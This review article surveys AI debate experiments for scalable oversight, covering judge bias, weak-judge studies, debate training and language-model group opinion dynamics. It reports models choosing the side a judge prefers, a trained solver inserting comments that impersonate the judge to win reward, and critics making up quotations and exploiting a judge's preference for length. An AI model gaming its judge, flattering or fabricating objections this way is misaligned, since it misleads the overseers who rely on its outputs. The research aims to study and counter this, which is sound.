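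Among the 242 judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could work through a checklist on the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. They note that similar measures have made courtroom judges' decisions less variable. To make judges more accurate, though, a checklist has to correct the errors they share as well as those on which they differ.

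### What a small shared push does to a vote

The altered presentations moved a random selection of readers in the same direction on average, so a larger jury would not necessarily offer protection. Suppose each judge is right 55% of the time in a neutral debate, and the dishonest side gains 8.6 points by changing its presentation. If the judges vote without consulting each other, the majority is right this often:

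| Number of judges | Neutral debate | Dishonest side uses the presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 46% |
| 3 | 57% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 23% |

The push reduces one judge's accuracy by nine percentage points and a 101-member jury's by about 61 points, because voting magnifies any small tendency the judges share. If each judge started out right 70% of the time, the same push would lower that to about 61%, and a large jury would still nearly always be right.

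An average shift could also mean either that the presentation sways almost everyone slightly or that it completely sways a minority and leaves the rest unaffected. In the second case, a developer could test judges on practice debates and drop the most susceptible. The experiment cannot distinguish the two cases because each participant judged only one main debate.

Liu and colleagues left confirmation bias out of their experiment because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. They also gave every reader of a debate the same text. They expect presentations tailored to the individual to leave more room for manipulation, but tailoring requires a debater to know something about the judge.

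### Choosing the side the judge prefers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the 2026 comparison, had already studied what models do with such knowledge. Their paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

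They first measured the opinions of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its opinion, and then reworded the question. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of the original 300. This tests whether an opinion is stable, but a model could give a stable answer without having anything like a human belief.

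The researchers then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's opinion, and asked which side the model preferred to defend. In one case, a model that put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge who was drawn to vigilante justice.

The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They rarely abandoned their opinions when the researchers did not describe the judge, and this difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini changed sides more often when they would be the judge's only adviser, while the two OpenAI models did so more often when they would face an opponent. The prospect of a rebuttal therefore did not reliably keep models to their own views.

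Carro and colleagues interpret this as *sycophancy*, which in AI research means telling people what they want to hear. But the models had been told to win, and choosing the easier side is a sensible way to do that. If a judge gives the truth a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, arguments that double those odds raise them only to 1 to 2, and the judge still picks the falsehood. A debater trying only to win should defend the truth if its arguments would more than quadruple those odds, and otherwise defend what the judge already thinks.

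### Convert arguments and flattery

If debaters adopt each judge's conclusion and argue well for it, opposed judges may end up further apart, because none of them has to change their mind. Converting, the strategy that polarised groups least in Kopecky's main simulation, also begins with what the listener believes, but a convert argument makes a listener who disagrees change some part of their view.

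Most debate experiments assign the sides, which prevents the crudest form of pandering, where both debaters argue for the answer the judge already believes. One debater must argue against the judge's opinion, and so has a reason to look for premises the judge accepts. In Irving and colleagues' original game, both debaters could choose the judge's answer. If that answer was wrong, a debater would gain by switching to the truth only if it could overcome the judge's prior belief.

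A debater with an assigned side may still choose premises that flatter the judge. It can appeal to a prejudice it knows is false, as long as the prejudice supports its answer. When Rahman and colleagues let debaters with assigned sides see the judge's profile, accuracy did not fall, but the judges in that test were role-playing copies of GPT-4o.

### The arguments that won and the arguments that read better

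Carro and colleagues did not test whether siding with the judge helps a debater win. They showed the description of the judge only to the debaters. The actual judge, the smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to remain objective and did not play the character. The debaters' choice of side is evidence of what they predicted would persuade the judge, and their predictions may have been wrong.

In the debates themselves, however, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions than when they argued against them. On questions without a right answer, arguing against its own opinion is the closest a model comes to lying. The researchers see the result as support for the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

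Ratings of individual arguments showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, and it usually preferred the one that went against that model's opinion. For all four models, it rated these arguments as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and produces more elaborate accounts, which may read as higher quality, but they doubt whether this finding carries over to AI systems.

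Haiku's own opinions could explain why the arguments with lower ratings won. When debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different pairs of debaters and with the sides swapped. On average, 84.5% of those verdicts favoured the same side. One side may have had the better case, but Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' opinions, a debater defending its own view was usually defending Haiku's too.

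In that case, the debaters' success would show how much it helps to agree with the judge, but would be little evidence about whether lying is hard. Testing them on questions where they and Haiku disagree would separate the two explanations. The debaters should still do better defending their own views if sincerity persuades, but better arguing against those views if agreement with the judge is what matters.

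## Weaker models as judges and debaters trained to win

A judge deciding whether a computer program works may have no prior belief about it for a debater to appeal to, but lacks the skill to tell a working program from a broken one. Irving and colleagues designed debate for judges in this position, and experimenters imitate it by giving the debaters one of three advantages. They can give the debaters a text that the judge cannot see. They can show everyone the same material but use a more skilled model as the debater than as the judge. Or they can give the debaters more computation, with more time to reason, more attempts or a tool that runs code.

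A debater who can read a text hidden from the judge can help just by quoting it. A debater whose only advantage is greater skill has a harder task. If the debate is about a bug in a program, for example, the judge may have already looked at the faulty line and seen nothing wrong. Extra computation can make the task easier, because a debater that has run the program on a thousand inputs can name the one on which it fails, and the judge can then check only that input.

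### Gains that depend on a hidden story

Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue about long texts in debates of one or two turns, and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. A year later, Michael and colleagues got better results with human debaters, which they credited to longer, more flexible debates in which the judge could take part. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* then found a similar advantage for debate with AI debaters.

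In both successful studies, only the debaters had the story. The advantage weakens when the judge can read it too, so Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and programming. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on those tasks, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

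In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) measured which part of a debate helps a judge that cannot see the story being debated. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained further on human judges' decisions. It was more capable than the debaters, so its disadvantage was not having the story.

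| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Reading a case for each answer accounts for seven of the nine points between the first row and the last. The consultants in the third row could not see each other's arguments, so the chance to reply can explain at most the other two points. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, were also as accurate as two-turn debates. When the story is hidden from the judge, debate therefore seems to help mainly because the judge sees the evidence for both answers.

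### Weak judges who see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge everything the debaters had. A *proposer* writes a solution, and a *critic*, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of rebuttals, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The original tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one. An update in June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The models in the other pairs were closer in ability.

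A judge who approved everything would have high accuracy whenever most solutions were right. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculate a score for each class of solution, right and wrong:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right one it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one it approves. The average of the two scores is the *macro-F1*. If a proposer were right 60.8% of the time, a judge who approved all its solutions would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The results in the June update were:

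| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
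| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate beat consultancy, but debate had a clear advantage over showing the judge only the solution in just four. On mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because consultancy lowered the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 whether it read a debate or only the solution, but 0.68 with consultancy, because a proposer that keeps defending its answer tends to win agreement even when it is wrong.

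In the three successful pairs of the original paper, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, without making them reject many more right ones. Reducing wrong approvals is the more valuable correction for a developer, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. Adding a second consultant to use more computation did not close the gap on programming. However, a simpler prompt for the judge reduced debate's advantage on programming from 14 points to 7 for the larger Qwen pair, mostly because consultancy improved.

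### What the critic has to know

To explain why debate failed in some pairs, Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones with how well the judge could when shown only the solution. In the original five pairs, debate helped only where the critic was better at this. A larger critic was not always better. On programming, gpt-oss-120B did slightly worse as a critic than its smaller judge did alone.

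The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, when it often just summarised the arguments. Judges in the successful pairs did their own checking at least 91% of the time after a full debate. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis, and they cannot fully separate it from the models' general ability.

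The June update suggests that even successful judges relied heavily on the critic's opinion. The larger Qwen judge's *recall*, the share of cases in a class that it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop may have come from problems that were hard for both models, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge of accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

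A judge who copies the critic needs an honest critic, and the critic in this protocol had no incentive to be dishonest, because it could agree with the proposer and earned nothing for winning. Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 study with science-fiction stories, objected in a comment that the protocol was closer to an aid for graders than to adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the larger Qwen pair on programming, the difference in approval rates would account for only about one of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

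Judges have less to copy when one debater must defend a falsehood. Carro and colleagues ran debates under this rule. GPT-5.2 improved when it had no assigned belief, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The debaters had a fairly small advantage over the judges, which already knew most of the answers.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In most of these experiments, the debaters were only prompted to debate, not trained to win. Training makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever won the judge's verdict, including any tricks. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better.

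Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters by having the model write two alternative speeches at each of its turns. They continued the debate from each speech and scored the speech by the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer, whether or not that answer was true. They then trained the model to make the higher-scoring speech more likely. Each of two rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches.

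The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the version at the start. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as its debaters improved, even though the judge learned nothing from these debates. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing. The judge accepted their answers about half the time, up from 36%, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

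By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The debaters' success rates with the original judge and with a different judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge used in training.

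Rewarding wins therefore moved verdicts slightly towards the truth, but this judge was a strong model that lacked only the story. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge limited by ability instead. The Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, while the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the trained model could at the start, but the trained model soon overtook it.

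In each round of training, the model first solves a problem as Alice, then writes a short critique as Bob. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25, and the algorithm adjusts the model to score higher in both roles. The researchers used the correct answers here only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one copy without Bob, on the judge's votes alone, and another directly on the correct answers.

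Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising, but Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice did not learn to insert these comments, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

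The peak was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with training on correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the other two. Kenton and colleagues value the stability more than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

### Better answers and better verdicts

A debate can train Alice to solve more problems without making the judge any better at assessing her solutions. To measure the verdicts separately, Kenton and colleagues use the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

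MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects and FP the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts all of them along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its coefficient is 0.40.

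The judge's coefficient fell steadily during training without Bob, but stayed level for much longer with Bob. Training on wins brought the verdicts of Arnesen's judge closer to the truth, but it only delayed the decline of this judge's verdicts while Alice's answers improved.

It did so only because the researchers limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length, one of the biases that Liu and colleagues tested with detective stories. Kenton and colleagues think debaters in training will usually end up exploiting the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also acknowledge that a word limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

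Kenton and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a less capable model on easier mathematics problems. Its answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Answers can improve while verdicts get worse because training depends on differences in reward. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones rejects most right answers, but still gives them three times the average reward of wrong ones.

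Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded and sometimes quibbled about a problem's wording. Prompts had little lasting effect on Alice either. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, training still brought her accuracy to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. They call this a mild test and leave testing models that have learned to deceive for later work.

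### Weaker judges and further replies

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge probably could not solve the problems by itself. Its verdicts were least reliable without Bob, more reliable with him, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to his critique. With that reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply did not help the stronger judge.

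Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from rebuttals at any level of ability. Training may explain the difference, because their critics had no reason to invent errors, whereas Bob, in front of the weakened judge, often made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. A rebuttal gives Alice a chance to expose this. But she also learned to write in capitals and make accusations against Bob, so the extra turn did not make the debates more honest in every respect.

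Even a critic that can recognise the truth may have trouble getting a judge to accept it. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too erratic to learn from.

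### Whether the critic has to compete

A developer could save effort by training only Alice and using an ordinary model as the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, tested this idea in 2026 without training any model. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each pairing of a solution with a critique. Picking the solutions the judge rated highest imitates training Alice, and picking the most damaging critiques imitates training Bob.

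On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critique made no further measurable difference. Extra computation alone did not explain the benefit on programming and puzzles, because debate still did better there than giving the proposer as much additional text to think in as the longest debate would have used. On formal proofs, the extra thinking did better.

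Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, along with Alice. In their preliminary experiments, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none.

The difference may arise because Arcadia Alignment selected among finished solutions, while Kenton and colleagues trained the model. Selection can find only tricks that the model already uses, while training can develop new ones and repeat them on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, reward hacking began sooner. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot study habits that carry over between questions. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for choosing among a model's solutions but inadequate for a long training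 run.

### Accuracy without recorded priors

These studies rarely record what the judges believed before the debate. Carro and colleagues argue that researchers need this information to separate the effect of a debate from what the judge already knew. It would also let them calculate the gap between judge groups.

The closest evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, who tested judges that saw only the solution. Without a debate, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions, while the Gemini and larger Qwen judges tended to approve incorrect ones. Debate reduced both kinds of error. But the judges assessed different solutions, so the test doesn't show whether debate would bring two judges who disagreed about the same solution closer together.

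Judges could polarise even as their overall accuracy rises during training. Arnesen and colleagues found an overall gain of four points. If half the judges started out right and half started out wrong, that gain could combine a ten-point rise in the first group with a two-point fall in the second, which would widen the gap between them by twelve points.

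## Language models that argue among themselves

Kopecky's agents exchange formulas and always agree on what follows from what, whereas people argue in sentences and often dispute whether a conclusion follows. Researchers can now simulate this kind of disagreement with language models that write and read arguments in sentences, with no separate judge. If groups of models polarised as the formal agents do, it would be harder to attribute the polarisation to the formal rules.

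### Twenty agents discuss drug policy

*Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (Betz, 2021) simulates 20 agents discussing whether to legalise drugs. Each agent's memory holds eight short posts, initially drawn from 660 contributions to the debating website Kialo. All the agents use GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to process and generate posts.

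To find an agent's opinion, the program gives GPT-2 the agent's eight posts and the start of a concluding sentence. It then calculates the *perplexity* of statements for and against legalisation as ways to finish that sentence. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability that the model gives each word (using a geometric mean), so likely statements have a low perplexity:

opinion = PPL(against) / (PPL(for) + PPL(against))

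If the statements in favour have a perplexity of 10 and those against have 15, the agent's opinion is 15/25, or 0.6, which is slightly in favour.

At each step, agents forget a post or two and take others from the group. Betz compared four ways to choose them:

- at random;
- at random, but only from agents whose opinions differ by less than 0.04 (*bounded confidence*);
- by confirmation bias, where an agent draws a second sample if the first does not fully support its opinion, and keeps the most supportive posts;
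- by homophily, where an agent takes posts from someone with a similar opinion.

Some agents only passed on existing posts. Others also had a 20% chance of writing a new one at each step, using GPT-2 set either to use only its most likely words (narrow) or to allow less likely ones (creative). This made 12 experiments, each with 150 runs of 150 steps.

| | Agents in a cluster | Clusters per run | Full consensus |
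|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on posts, random choice | 6% | about 0.3 | Never |
| Pass on posts, homophily | Over 70% | 1.65 | In some runs |
| Write creatively, any rule | 30–60% | 1.5–2 | Under 2% of runs |
| Write narrowly, any rule | Over 90% | About 1 | Over 70% of runs |

When agents only passed on posts, homophily often produced opposed camps, as in earlier formal models. Confirmation bias rarely produced them, and it left opinions closer together than any other rule. But once agents wrote their own posts, how they wrote mattered more than how they chose what to remember. Narrow writing cut the spread of opinions to about a tenth of the spread among agents who only passed on posts.

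In the version published in 2022, Betz suggests that an agent writes posts that fit what it already remembers, other agents adopt them, and the group's memories become more alike. Creative writing can break up such a group. In one run, an agent remembered six posts for legalisation and none against, then wrote that legal drugs would lead to violent crime. Two steps later, half of the posts it remembered opposed legalisation, and its opinion had fallen from 0.64 to 0.49. Kopecky's speakers cannot change their own minds this way because they never argue against their own position.

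The experiments covered only one topic, and two thirds of the initial posts favoured legalisation. The agents' positions also changed easily, because they depended only on the eight posts in their memory. Later models can follow an instruction to defend a position, but training has also given them default views on many topics.

### Newer models and their default views

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 80 rounds. They prompted each agent to start for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism. In 50 runs on Bitcoin, the standard deviation of opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.4 to 0.1.

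The agents' starting opinions were poor predictors of the position they would agree on. A standard model, in which everyone repeatedly averages their neighbours' opinions, predicted the final stance correctly 32% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while those that started mostly against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, groups tended to drift in favour.

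*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) reports a similar drift in pairs of agents discussing 12 topics. With five of the six models, the two agents' opinions converged, usually in the first round, and moved largely towards the model's answer when asked alone. Pairs using Grok 4.1 Fast stayed about as far apart as they began. When the researchers trained one model on opinionated Telegram messages about climate change, the point of agreement moved towards the opinions in those messages. Agreement among copies of a model may therefore reflect its training data and give little evidence of which side had the better arguments.

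More recent models do not seem to polarise unprompted either. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. None moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion. In groups that began as two opposed communities, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. When prompts gave the agents a confirmation bias, the gap stayed about the same.

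Discussion didn't always bring agreement. When six agents debated in ordinary prose, groups of Claude or GPT agents ended with an average spread of less than 5 points on a 100-point scale, while groups of DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen agents ended with spreads of 59 to 76 points.

Yang also tested whether groups that agreed had combined their members' opinions or fallen back on what the model already knew. In one test, agents estimated how much of the Earth's surface is covered by water, which is about 71%. Groups of Qwen agents ended near that figure whether they started at 15% or 90%, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting point. Qwen gave the same answer when asked alone, which suggests that its groups reached the truth by falling back on what the model already knew.

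Agents can polarise when they choose whom to engage with. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a simulation by Piao and colleagues in which thousands of agents preferred to engage with others who shared their initial views, and split into like-minded clusters. The same preference, known as homophily, divided Betz's agents and many agents in formal models.

### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

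The term *multi-agent debate* usually refers to a method in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Unlike the debaters in a debate protocol, they have no assigned sides and earn nothing for exposing a mistake. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this method with an immediate vote, using five copies of a model. These are the average scores on seven sets of test questions when every agent could see all the others' answers:

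| | One agent | Immediate vote | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit by modeling an agent's belief in the right answer as a *martingale*, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is another example.

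Suppose an agent's belief is a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It hears one answer from a peer with the same tally and adds it to its own. There is a 60% chance that the peer is right, which makes the tally 4 to 2 and the belief 66.7%. There is a 40% chance that the peer is wrong, which makes the tally 3 to 3 and the belief 50%. The expected belief is

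0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

An agent's belief may rise or fall in any single discussion, but over many discussions the changes cancel out, so on average its belief stays where it started. The same is true of every later round, as long as the agent's belief equals the average belief of the peers it hears.

Discussion can still make a vote worse, because the agents' errors stop being independent. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time when they err independently, but only 60% when discussion leads them all to the same answer.

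The theorem assumes that an agent treats every answer as one more vote, no matter how good its reasoning is. The condition on average beliefs holds if the agents are identical and all hear each other. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. However, the models were fairly small, and most tests used identical agents.

The result changes if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. If the agent in the example counts a right answer twice and a wrong one once, its expected belief becomes 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 63%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected correctness rises in a version of the model where agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence is correlated with being right. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning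 a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary discussion.

The martingale result is therefore not an argument against debate protocols, whose rewards are meant to give right answers this advantage. It applies better to judges who share their verdicts after a debate. Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models did conform, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

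### How conformity magnifies a small bias

Strong conformity can also push a group in a predictable direction. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from physics in which each agent chooses between two options:

m(t+1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)]

Here m is the average choice, from −1 if everyone picks the first option to 1 if everyone picks the second. J is the strength of conformity, h is a bias that all the agents share, and β is high when their choices contain little randomness. If βJ is above 1, even a tiny bias can lead nearly the whole group to pick the same option.

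For example, when β is 1.5 and h is 0.05, agents who ignore each other (J = 0) pick the favoured option 54% of the time. If J is 1 and the group starts evenly split, the share rises to about 94%. With more randomness (β = 0.5), it stays near 52%. In Choi and colleagues' model, agents respond in proportion to their peers' answers, so a small majority doesn't tend to grow. Above Okawa's threshold, agents respond more than proportionally.

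The formula describes very large groups, and the change is more gradual in small ones. Okawa tested the idea with ten copies of GPT-4.1 nano choosing investments and six copies of an older GPT model comparing chatbot answers. When the models' randomness setting was low, a modest initial preference for American shares, or for answers from the same model, became a consensus within one or two rounds. Mixing different kinds of agents weakened the effect. Agreement in these groups reflected a shared bias and came with worse decisions.

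### Copies of one model and a divided public

People also defer to majorities, so an experiment needs a human comparison to show whether models do so too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and they often get it wrong. Shao replaced each person with a copy of a DeepSeek model that started from that person's answer.

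Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended up unanimous, compared with 85% of the model's groups in its ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups were unanimous, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also ran groups in which the agents could not see each other's messages. In chat mode, only 31% of these groups were unanimous, compared with 87% when messages were visible, so most of that agreement came from agents influencing each other. In reasoning mode, 91% were unanimous even when the messages were hidden. Those agents had started from different people's answers and separately reached the same one, presumably because they were copies of the same model. An observer who saw only the final answers might have attributed the agreement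 to discussion.

The assigned opinions were also weak. Only 35% of final answers in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode matched the starting answer. Some of the changes were corrections, so a low percentage is not necessarily a fault. But Brockers and colleagues found that some agents did not express their assigned opinion even before the discussion began. Such agents are poor stand-ins for people who have held an opinion for years.

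Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that debate would reconcile a divided public. Prompting agents to resist unwelcome arguments also does not show that people would resist them.

### A test of the four strategies

Nobody seems to have tested the attack, fortify, convert and undercut strategies with language models. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) counts "undercutters" in models' replies to attacks on a speaker's character, but in argumentation theory an undercutter is usually an objection to the step from premises to conclusion.

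An experiment could start with a factual question and about 20 related statements that can serve as premises. Researchers would build agents from several different models, training half on documents that support the right answer and half on documents that support a wrong one. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs from such training usually survived challenges better than beliefs given in a prompt. Questioning each agent before any discussion would show whether the training had worked.

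Throughout the discussion, every agent would privately mark each statement true, false or undecided. A speaker would see the target's marks and use one of the four strategies. A separate model would check that the speaker had followed the instructions, and the target would say whether the conclusion follows.

Some groups should start with mixed opinions and others split into two opposed camps. In the formal simulation, completely opposed camps never move if everyone attacks or fortifies. Language models might move, because an argument can make them doubt a premise they had accepted. A control group would mark the same lists the same number of times without reading any messages, to show how far opinions drift towards the models' defaults without discussion.

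The researchers would need to report accuracy on the main question, the gap between the two camps and the divergence across all the statements. Agents in the same group influence each other, so the sample size is the number of groups. Kopecky's attack and undercut groups differed in divergence by 0.10. If the standard deviation among groups using the same strategy were 0.15, the researchers would need about 35 groups per strategy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. They could then show the finished discussions to separate judges, half from each side, to test whether arguments that bring the speakers' views closer together have the same effect on people who only read them.
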